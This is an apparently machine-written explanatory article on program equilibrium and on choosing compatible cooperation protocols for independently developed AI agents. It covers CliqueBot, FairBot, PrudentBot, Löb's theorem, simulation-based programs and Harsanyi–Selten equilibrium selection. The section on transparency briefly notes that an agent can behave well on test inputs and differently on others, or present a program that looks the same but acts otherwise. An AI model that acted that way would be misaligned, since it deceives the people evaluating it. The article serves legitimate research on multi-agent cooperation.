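# Choosing and standardizing cooperation protocols across independently developed AI systems

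## Why independently built AI agents face a choice among cooperative programs

A cooperation protocol is a rule by which an AI agent decides when to cooperate, with whom and on what terms. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It matters in practice because companies deploy agents that negotiate contracts, grant refunds or manage money, each for its own principal (the person or organization it acts for), and these agents increasingly deal with agents built by others. Unlike a human negotiator, a program is a text that another program can read before either of them acts.

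Researchers have known since the 1980s that programs that read each other's code can cooperate where ordinary players would cheat each other. They have also found that many different programs achieve this, that these programs divide the gains differently, and that a program that cooperates flawlessly with its own copies may fail completely with one designed differently. Developers who work independently must therefore choose a protocol without controlling what the others choose.

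### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a simple version in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each of two players can either cooperate, which adds 3 to the other player's payoff, or defect, which adds 1 to their own. In each cell of the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

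| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 earns one more by defecting, whatever player 2 does: 4 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same is true for player 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Scholars have modelled arms races, pollution and the overuse of common resources as social dilemmas of this type (Clifton, 2020, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*).

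In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then acts on its player's behalf in the base game (the underlying interaction), which here is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the field's central concept, a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one alone. Tennenholtz built on the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

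The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later writers named it CliqueBot. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it through McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.

CliqueBot is in equilibrium with itself, and the argument takes three steps.

1. Both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy compares the other's text with its own, finds no difference and cooperates. Each player earns 3.
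2. Suppose player 2 submits any other text instead. Player 1's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects.
3. Against a defecting opponent, player 2's new program earns 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Either is less than 3, so player 2 has no reason to switch. The same holds for player 1.

The players meet once, don't need to trust each other and have no court to enforce a deal. The punishment for cheating is built into the program and takes effect in the same round. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

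Letting programs read each other's code adds cooperative equilibria but does not remove mutual defection. Two programs that always defect, whatever they read, also form a program equilibrium. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game (one in which no player randomizes) survives in the program game.

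### How a stray space destroys cooperation

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so even a difference in wording leads to defection. Suppose two developers independently write the same rule. Player 1 submits "if the programs are identical, cooperate; otherwise defect". Player 2 submits "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The rules are equivalent, but the texts differ, so both programs defect. Each player earns 1, the same as if neither program could read the other's code.

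Oesterheld gives this example in the AXRP interview and adds that one extra space would have the same effect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch makes the same point with a changed comment, a line the computer ignores when it runs the program.

The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because player 2 could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by submitting an exact copy of player 1's file. To do so, player 2 must either see that file before the deadline or agree on it with player 1 beforehand. Oesterheld grants that players can sometimes reach such an agreement, with one proposing a text and the other accepting it. This works for a two-line program, but much less well for programs that different teams write at different times and that do many other things. An agent that buys supplies for one company and an agent that sells them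 for another will differ in their instructions, tools and data, so requiring identical files would in effect require both companies to use the same agent.

A natural fix is to compare what programs do instead of how they are written, but "same behaviour" is hard to define. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, observed that the two wordings behave differently, since each cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the other. A definition of "same behaviour" that covers both has to ignore how each treats the other, even though that is the behaviour in question. Researchers have since designed programs that cooperate without being copies, by proving or simulating what the partner will do. These designs avoid the problem of the stray space but raise their own compatibility questions.

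### The folk theorem and the surplus of equilibria

Fragility matters because there is more than one sensible program to write, as Tennenholtz's main theorem shows. Tennenholtz proved that the payoff combinations program equilibria can produce are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A combination is feasible if some way of playing the base game produces it. It is individually rational if every player gets at least their threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to. Economists call results of this form folk theorems. The classic ones concern games that the same players repeat many times, whereas Tennenholtz's holds for a game played once.

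The proof generalizes CliqueBot. Everyone submits the same program, which specifies what each player should do and a punishment for each player. If all the program texts match, each program carries out its player's part of the plan. If exactly one player submits a different program, the others carry out the punishment for that player. The deviator then gets no more than their threat point, so they gain nothing by deviating.

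In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1 for each player. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability *p*. Player 2 then earns 3*p*, and player 1 earns 4 − *p*. If *p* = 1, both earn 3. If *p* = 0.6, a case that Oesterheld mentions, player 1 earns 3.4 and player 2 earns 1.8. Player 2 may find this unfair, but would get only 1 by deviating if player 1's program defects against anything except the agreed text. *p* can fall as low as one third, where player 2 gets exactly 1 and player 1 gets about 3.67. The same divisions are possible with the players' roles reversed.

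So the possible divisions form a continuum from (3.67, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, 3.67). All of them are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An unlimited number of programs support each division, because adding a comment to one such program creates a new program that is in equilibrium with itself, gives the same payoffs and defects against the old one. The construction has the same weakness as CliqueBot because the proof relies on comparing program texts, as Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025).

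Game theorists call the resulting difficulty equilibrium selection: getting all players to play their parts of the same equilibrium when there are several.

### Pure coordination and bargaining

The difficulty of selecting an equilibrium depends on whether the players care which one they reach. Two versions of CliqueBot that differ by a space both yield payoffs of (3, 3), so the developers have no reason to prefer either version and only need to use the same one. This is a pure coordination problem, a game with several efficient equilibria among which the players are indifferent. A standard example is choosing whether to drive on the left or the right.

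AI systems can fail even at this easy problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, so the figures show how such failures can arise but don't estimate how often they occur. Agents with a shared goal can easily avoid the problem if they have time to talk. One announces what it will do and the rest follow, since none has a reason to lie or deviate.

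Talk helps less when the players rank the equilibria differently. They then face a bargaining problem, as in the choice between a program with payoffs of (3, 3) and one with payoffs of (3.4, 1.8). *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together but disagree on the composer. In the article's variant, one concert gives the larger total benefit and the other gives the more equal split, so two reasonable standards of fairness favor different concerts.

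A small game with the same structure can be used to compare methods of choosing a protocol. Two developers each build one of two protocols into their agent. The payoffs are separate from those of the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

| | Player 2 uses protocol A | Player 2 uses protocol B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 uses protocol A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 uses protocol B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Protocol A yields a larger total than protocol B, 5 against 4, but B divides its total equally. Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B, though both prefer either protocol to the fallback. The fallback is what the players do and receive when their protocols do not match, and here they receive nothing.

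Both matching pairs are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, the players randomize. Player 1 picks A with probability two thirds, and player 2 picks A with probability one third, so they mismatch five times out of nine. Player 1's expected payoff is about 1.33 and player 2's is about 0.67. Each does worse than if both had settled on the protocol that player likes less.

If the agents meet many times, a sensible compromise is to alternate between A and B, for an average of (3, 1.5). But alternating is one more protocol the developers must agree on. If one agent starts with A and the other starts with B, they will mismatch in every round for as long as both keep alternating.

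### The deployment game

The players in Clifton's deployment game are the principals, who face this problem in practice. Each principal's move is the agent it deploys. All principals deploy at the same time, and the agents then act for the rest of the game, each choosing its actions from what it has observed so far. The model assumes that every agent faithfully pursues its principal's interests, in order to separate coordination failures from alignment failures, in which an agent does not do what its principal wants. A set of agents is in equilibrium if no principal could do better by deploying a different design, given what the others have deployed.

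Ideally, the principals would reach an equilibrium that maximizes some welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining everyone's payoffs. This is not guaranteed, because the folk theorem for repeated games implies that the deployment game has a vast number of equilibria. Even principals who agree on the welfare function may have to coordinate on one of several sets of agents that maximize it equally well.

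In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result no matter what the opponent does, so a developer can perfect a chess program without knowing its future opponents. Hammond and colleagues stress that this guarantee disappears once players have interests in common. In the two-protocol game, always using A is part of one equilibrium and always using B is part of another, but an agent that always uses A and an agent that always uses B earn nothing together. Inspecting either agent alone would not reveal an error by its developer. In tests with the same protocol on both sides, player 1 saw payoffs of 4 and 1, and player 2 saw payoffs of 2 and 2.

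Independent development makes such clashes more likely. An article from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent loses reward in training whenever it fails to reach agreement with its training partners, so it learns to get along with partners like them. Its training doesn't push it to reach agreement with agents trained by another company. The article compares this with people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. University students in Western countries offered on average between 42 and 48 percent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Most studies that paired people from different cultures found less cooperation than among people from the same culture. The article treats this as weak evidence, since distrust of strangers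 alone would produce the same pattern.

Agreement on a protocol may still not be enough, because agents also act on priors, the probabilities they assign before they have evidence, for example to the possibility that a threat is a bluff. The standard theory of games with private information assumes that all players start from the same prior and know that they do. Separately built agents may not, and Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. Suppose the target of a threat loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should give in only if it thinks the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20 percent. The threatening agent believes that the target puts this chance at 30 percent, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The target in fact puts it at 10 percent and refuses. The threatening agent then carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both. A shared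 prior would have prevented this, because the target would have given in at 30 percent and the threatening agent would not have made the threat at 10 percent.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent's priors could come from accidents such as the random starting values of a neural network or the mix of partners it met in training. Experience may not correct these priors, since many different models of another agent can fit the same observed behaviour.

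### How much real agents can see of one another

The program game assumes that each agent reads all of the other's code and can understand it. Current AI systems are far from meeting this assumption. Most of an agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, and Levine writes that even the network's engineers often cannot understand its workings except by reading the text it produces while reasoning. Companies also commonly let outsiders query a model without showing them its internals.

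Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can each swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that the pure equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent from outside may not help, because the agent can behave well on the test inputs and differently on others.

Partial visibility may be enough for cooperation, though. The same researchers ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight fixed programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 percent sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and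 every simulated population reached it. That threshold depends on the eight programs used, so it will not carry over to real systems, and the researchers acknowledge that toy programs are far from large language models. Still, the result gives some hope that agents can cooperate without full transparency if they do not require certainty, though programs that did require it needed full transparency to cooperate.

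Developers can also make the relevant part of an agent readable. Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code by which it allocates donations. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write short programs to play for them, which turns an opaque policy into one that others can inspect. They also tested how well models understand such code by showing them each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every identifier in the code. Newer models probably do better. But the task was easier than a program game in one respect, because the partner was a fixed program that did not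 read the other program's code.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses short plain-English documents as strategies instead of code. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to formally verify a program written by an adversary, and argues that what anyone knows about a real agent comes from investigation and summary. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and a language model makes that choice after reading both players' documents. Rewording a strategy no longer breaks cooperation, although the model can misjudge a document.

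Incompatible protocols are still a problem. Two of Glass's nine strategies were conditional cooperators that had rules for treating players who always share. "Cooperation coalition" refuses to share with anyone who gives to exploiters, which includes players who give to everybody. "Chivalry" treats each partner as that partner would treat someone who always shares. Each strategy shared with its own copies, but when the two met, each took everything from the other, even though both documents were in full view.

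## Checking which cooperative programs work with each other

Unlike CliqueBot, several later programs can cooperate with partners that are not exact copies of them. Before choosing among these programs, a developer should check whether they cooperate with each other, because if they all do, the choice hardly matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they mostly cooperate with each other. This result is weaker when programs have limited time to compute, when there are more than two players, and especially when the game has several cooperative outcomes.

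### Four alternatives to CliqueBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe what computer programs do. Vladimir Slepnev proposed the idea in an unpublished draft, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed the theory in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

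Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the same program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also introduced CIMCIC, "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". CIMCIC needs to prove less than FairBot does, only that the opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC is also unexploitable.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. PrudentBot adds a second test to FairBot's, requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold virus, which could mutate into something worse but doesn't. Nobody concludes that a person with a cold should repay the virus by infecting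 their friends. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) relaxes the second test to cover programs that randomize. Its version of PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld designed in 2019, uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting action. Without the first step, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.05, a chain of simulations includes 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates outright, and each program before it copies that cooperation. Cooperating outright makes the program slightly exploitable. DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average, so defecting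 is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3.

### Which pairs cooperate

The table shows which pairs reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the proof-based programs can search without limit.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CliqueBot | yes | no | no | no | no |
| FairBot | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
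| CIMCIC | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PrudentBot | no | yes | yes | yes | if θ ≤ 1 − ε |
| ε-grounded FairBot | no | yes | yes | if θ ≤ 1 − ε | yes |

Barasz and colleagues had already shown that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate, and Critch and colleagues had shown the same for FairBot and CIMCIC. Oesterheld proved the remaining cases. He also showed that every cooperating pair among the last four programs is an equilibrium, because no opponent can do better against any of them than mutual cooperation. So a developer who has built CIMCIC and learns that the partner uses FairBot gains nothing by switching to FairBot. Only CliqueBot does not cooperate with the others, and they do not cooperate with it, except that the ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability ε and is exploited when it does.

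### Löb's theorem and why the proofs succeed

FairBot cooperates with its own copy, though this is not obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do, and around 95 percent guessed that it would defect.

They were wrong because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic can prove the conditional "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for a given statement, it can also prove the statement itself. Peano arithmetic can't prove this conditional for every statement, but it can when the statement is about programs that act on finding a proof of it.

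The case of FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot shows how this works. Let S be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If S has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. This is FairBot's definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or runs FairBot and copies it.
3. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 and 2 use only the definitions of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional.
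4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove S.
5. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does the same. Each player earns 3.

Oesterheld explains that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because it has to prove that its own cooperation would bring about its partner's, and that follows directly from the partner's definition.

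Intuition can also lead us to expect cooperation between programs that actually defect. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Their defection is self-fulfilling for the same reason that FairBot's cooperation is.

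When CUPOD meets FairBot, CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved this in 2026, using a proof system in which "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols. Swapping the two words turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. A developer might well have thought CUPOD a reasonable partner for FairBot, but would have received a payoff of 0.

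### When a threshold prevents cooperation

The one condition in the table shows that two sound designs can fail to cooperate because of a single number. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε against any program, including DefectBot. It therefore defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, and it passes PrudentBot's second test only if θ is at most 1 − ε.

Suppose ε = 0.05, so that the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot 95 percent of the time. If PrudentBot's threshold is 0.90, the test succeeds, both programs cooperate and each earns 3. If the threshold is 0.99, no proof exists and PrudentBot defects. Its partner then cooperates with probability 0.05 and otherwise copies the defection. PrudentBot earns 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 on average, and the ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.95.

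Neither developer would notice the problem by testing their program only against others of its own kind, because two PrudentBots cooperate whatever their thresholds, and so do two ε-grounded FairBots with different values of ε within the permitted range. The original PrudentBot in effect had a threshold of 1, so it defects against every ε-grounded FairBot.

A threshold of one third fixes this. PrudentBot then cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot at every value of ε up to 2/3. It still defects against CooperateBot, and it stays unexploitable because its first test is unchanged. The only drawback is that it can no longer take advantage of programs that cooperate with DefectBot some of the time.

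### Which programs survive in equilibrium

Duclaux and colleagues worked out which programs players would submit if they could choose from a library of eight, which pairwise compatibility alone doesn't settle. The library contained FairBot, CUPOD, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four programs that simulate the opponent against fixed test programs. One of these four, TitForTatBot, treats its opponent as that opponent would treat CooperateBot. Each payoff was 1 lower than in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, which doesn't change the equilibria.

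Players may also randomize over programs, so the equilibria can form ranges. The enumeration lists 21 corner points of these ranges, called extreme equilibria, in three separate components. Both players cooperate with certainty in 16 of them and defect with certainty in 4. The remaining one is a mixture in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with a probability of at least 1/9. This is because players would gain by defecting if no program punished it. In one of the equilibria, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot with probability 1/3. DefectBot would score 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against FairBot, an average of exactly 3, the same as cooperating. If the mixture contained any more CooperateBot, defecting would score more than cooperating.

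This is a good argument for FairBot, but it depends on which programs are in the library. Neither PrudentBot nor the ε-grounded FairBot was among the original eight. When the researchers enlarged the library to twelve programs, including CIMCIC, some fully cooperative equilibria also used CIMCIC. Two copies of CIMCIC form such an equilibrium without FairBot.

No program can be compatible with every other program. Barasz and colleagues show that if two programs of their proof-based type behave differently against some opponent of that type, a third program exists that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Duclaux and colleagues built an extreme example, a program that cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of FairBot. Developers have little reason to build such a program, so it matters less in practice than the differences among designs people might use.

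### Limits of proof search

The FairBot in the table can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. A practical version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch and colleagues used it to show that two FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, and that FairBot and CIMCIC do as well.

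Nobody yet knows how large the character limit on proofs must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Ten characters are too few even to prove that DefectBot defects. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are plenty for that, but proofs about another proof-searching program may need more. The time needed to search all possible proofs in alphabetical order also grows exponentially with their length.

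Critch and colleagues point out that two programs can finish in a fraction of a second if both try the known proof of mutual cooperation first. But the details of that proof depend on how each program is written, and it is an open question how far two implementations can differ before this shortcut fails. Developers who rely on it need to agree on roughly what the proof looks like, which brings back a mild form of CliqueBot's requirement.

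PrudentBot has a more serious difficulty because, to cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot would defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because it searches for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate and finds none, and a proof that a search of length *k* has failed may be longer than *k*. With unlimited search, PrudentBot solves this by running its second test in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This doesn't help a program with a length limit, which can only search for longer.

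Duclaux and colleagues gave all programs the same limit and found that the bounded PrudentBot's behaviour depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. It either cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copies or defects against all three. Three of the "yes" entries for PrudentBot are therefore established only for an idealized program. Until the problem is solved, FairBot and CIMCIC are the safer choices among the proof-based designs. The same problem affects two of FairBot's pairings in the eight-program library. The count of three components assumes the unfavourable answer. The favourable answer gives five, but the fully cooperative component is the same in both cases.

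Differences between proof systems cause less trouble. According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different axioms, as long as their proof systems share a core in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove that they share it. One system may have an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent while the other has an axiom that it isn't, although a FairBot with a false axiom loses its guarantee against exploitation.

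However, some cooperative programs fail to cooperate with each other. WaitFairBot follows FairBot's rule, but its cooperation also depends on a consistency condition that its designers can make as demanding as they like. If the condition is demanding enough, FairBot, PrudentBot and every other program of their type that defects against DefectBot fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot, because they cannot prove in their own systems that WaitFairBot will cooperate.

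A harder limit is that proofs require code one can reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem because a program can run a network without proving anything about it.

### Simulation with more than two players

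The ε-grounded FairBot runs into problems when there are three players. A program that simulates both of its partners starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, and each of these does the same. At ε = 0.05, every simulation leads to 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth generation contains about 600 on average and the process may never end. Simulating only one partner, chosen at random, avoids this growth. But if that partner defects, the program cannot determine whether it is cheating or punishing the third player for cheating, and therefore which player to punish.

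Cooper and colleagues solve this with shared randomness, a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program treats the interaction as one round of an imaginary repeated game and uses the sequence to determine how many rounds came before. It then simulates all the players in those earlier rounds and responds to what they did. The simulations always end because each one goes back to an earlier round. These programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point, much as in Tennenholtz's theorem but without comparing texts. If the programs also store and reuse simulation results, their average running time stays finite.

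The result fails without shared randomness. A counterexample is a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves nothing for those who cooperated. At most two pirates can do this, in numerical order. Pirates can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers together enforce a split of 9 each, but a single lawyer is no use against a defector.

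Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs now draw their random numbers separately, and pirate 1 can arrange for each to detect the defection independently with probability at most 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, the response works only if both detect the defection, which has a probability of only 9/16. Pirate 1 then earns 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still earns about 10.66. Both payoffs are more than 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

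This result extends to all programs that learn about their partners only by simulation, under a mild condition about when the programs stop. Without shared randomness, none of them can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, but programs that compare texts can.

This problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In those games, simulation can sustain cooperation even when every program draws its own random numbers. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of them, since each action adds a fixed amount to one player's payoff. Many real interactions are not, because the value of one party's action often depends on what the others do. Developers who want simulation-based agents to work in larger groups would therefore benefit from agreeing on a public source of random numbers, which is much less to agree on than a whole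 program.

### When there are several ways to cooperate

The most important limit on the compatibility results, even with unlimited computation, is that all the programs in the table have the same target, because each treats cooperation as a single action that a player either takes or doesn't. Most games have several cooperative outcomes, and even the Prisoner's Dilemma has many once players can randomize.

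Suppose player 1's developer aims for the division in which player 1 cooperates with probability 0.6 and player 2 always cooperates, for payoffs of (3.4, 1.8). Player 2's developer aims for (3, 3). Both write programs in the style of FairBot:

- Player 1's program cooperates with probability 0.6 if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with certainty. Otherwise it defects.
- Player 2's program cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with certainty. Otherwise it defects.

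Player 1's program never cooperates with certainty, so player 2's program finds no proof and defects. Player 1's program then finds no proof either and also defects. Each player earns 1, even though both programs are unexploitable and free of errors, and each can read the other completely. If player 2's program had accepted a probability of 0.6, the argument from Löb's theorem would have worked, and the payoffs would have been 3.4 and 1.8.

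Barasz and colleagues recognized this problem in 2014. They note that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the interaction into a coordination or bargaining game, which their theory cannot resolve. They expect larger groups to be harder still, and give the example of three agents that must divide a fixed prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. Any two agents could form that majority and leave the third with nothing, and reading each other's code would not settle which two.

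## Choosing by payoff and by risk

Two developers could keep their programs from clashing if each worked out separately which cooperative outcome to aim for and both got the same answer. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to make this possible in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Their theory picks exactly one equilibrium of any game, using only the game's mathematical structure and ignoring history, habit and the names of the options. Anyone who knows the payoffs and does the calculation should get the same result.

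The theory has two criteria for comparing equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Risk dominance concerns what players stand to lose if they are wrong about what the others will do. The two criteria can favor different equilibria.

### The stag hunt

The standard example of such a conflict is the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each hunter's share is worth 1. A hunter who goes after hares instead gets *x*, a number between 0 and 1, whatever the other does.

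| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, *x* |
| Player 1 hunts hare | *x*, 0 | *x*, *x* |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the other at every *x* below 1, but that doesn't always make it the obvious choice. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) imagine a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines, which is a stag hunt with *x* = 0.9. They believe many people would hesitate to accept, even if they could talk to the other person first.

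In two-by-two games, Harsanyi and Selten measure risk by deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium, written *d*, is what that player would lose by switching alone. Equilibrium A risk-dominates equilibrium B if

*d*₁(A) × *d*₂(A) > *d*₁(B) × *d*₂(B).

A hunter who switches alone loses 1 − *x* at the stag equilibrium and *x* at the hare equilibrium, so stag is risk-dominant only if *x* is below one half. At *x* = 0.8, the product of the two hunters' losses is 0.04 for stag and 0.64 for hare. In a symmetric two-action game like this, the risk-dominant action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action.

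Measuring one player's payoffs in different units multiplies both products by the same number, so it doesn't change the result. Developers can therefore apply the formula without deciding how to weigh one principal's gains against another's.

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance using the tracing procedure, a model of how uncertain players might arrive at shared expectations. In the stag hunt with *x* = 0.8, the procedure works as follows.

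1. Each player knows that the solution is one of the two equilibria, but not which. The player gives the stag equilibrium some probability, and the other player considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. A player hunts stag only if that probability is above 0.8. The chance of this is 0.2, so each player starts by expecting the other to hunt stag with probability 0.2.
3. Given that expectation, stag is worth 0.2 and hare 0.8, so both plan to hunt hare.
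4. The procedure gradually shifts weight from the initial expectations to the players' actual plans, and players change their plans whenever this pays. Here neither has a reason to change, and the procedure ends with both hunting hare.

In two-by-two games, the tracing procedure agrees with the product formula. In larger games, A may risk-dominate B and B may risk-dominate C without A risk-dominating C.

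### Which criterion comes first

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority and used risk dominance only where payoff dominance did not single out an equilibrium. They held that rational players can count on each other to see that they all prefer the same equilibrium. A related argument is that players who know they would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could talk can hunt stag without talking.

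Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that talk may not help. Suppose a hare hunter does better when the other player hunts stag, perhaps because more hares are left. Each player then wants the other to hunt stag, so each has a reason to promise to hunt stag whatever they plan to do, and the promise carries no information. Harsanyi and Selten discussed this objection in their book's postscript and conceded that their case for payoff dominance was not compelling.

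Harsanyi later dropped payoff comparisons. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, then selects the most probable one.

### What a conditional cooperator risks

Reading the partner's code changes the balance between the two criteria. Suppose two developers face the Prisoner's Dilemma and each chooses between FairBot and DefectBot. Building FairBot lowers a developer's payoff by *c*, which covers engineering, computing time and any disadvantage of disclosing code.

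| | Player 2 submits FairBot | Player 2 submits DefectBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 submits FairBot | 3 − *c*, 3 − *c* | 1 − *c*, 1 |
| Player 1 submits DefectBot | 1, 1 − *c* | 1, 1 |

The deviation loss is 2 − *c* at mutual cooperation and *c* at mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore payoff-dominant for *c* below 2 but risk-dominant only for *c* below 1, so the criteria conflict when *c* is between 1 and 2. The game is the stag hunt with *x* = *c*/2, up to a change of scale.

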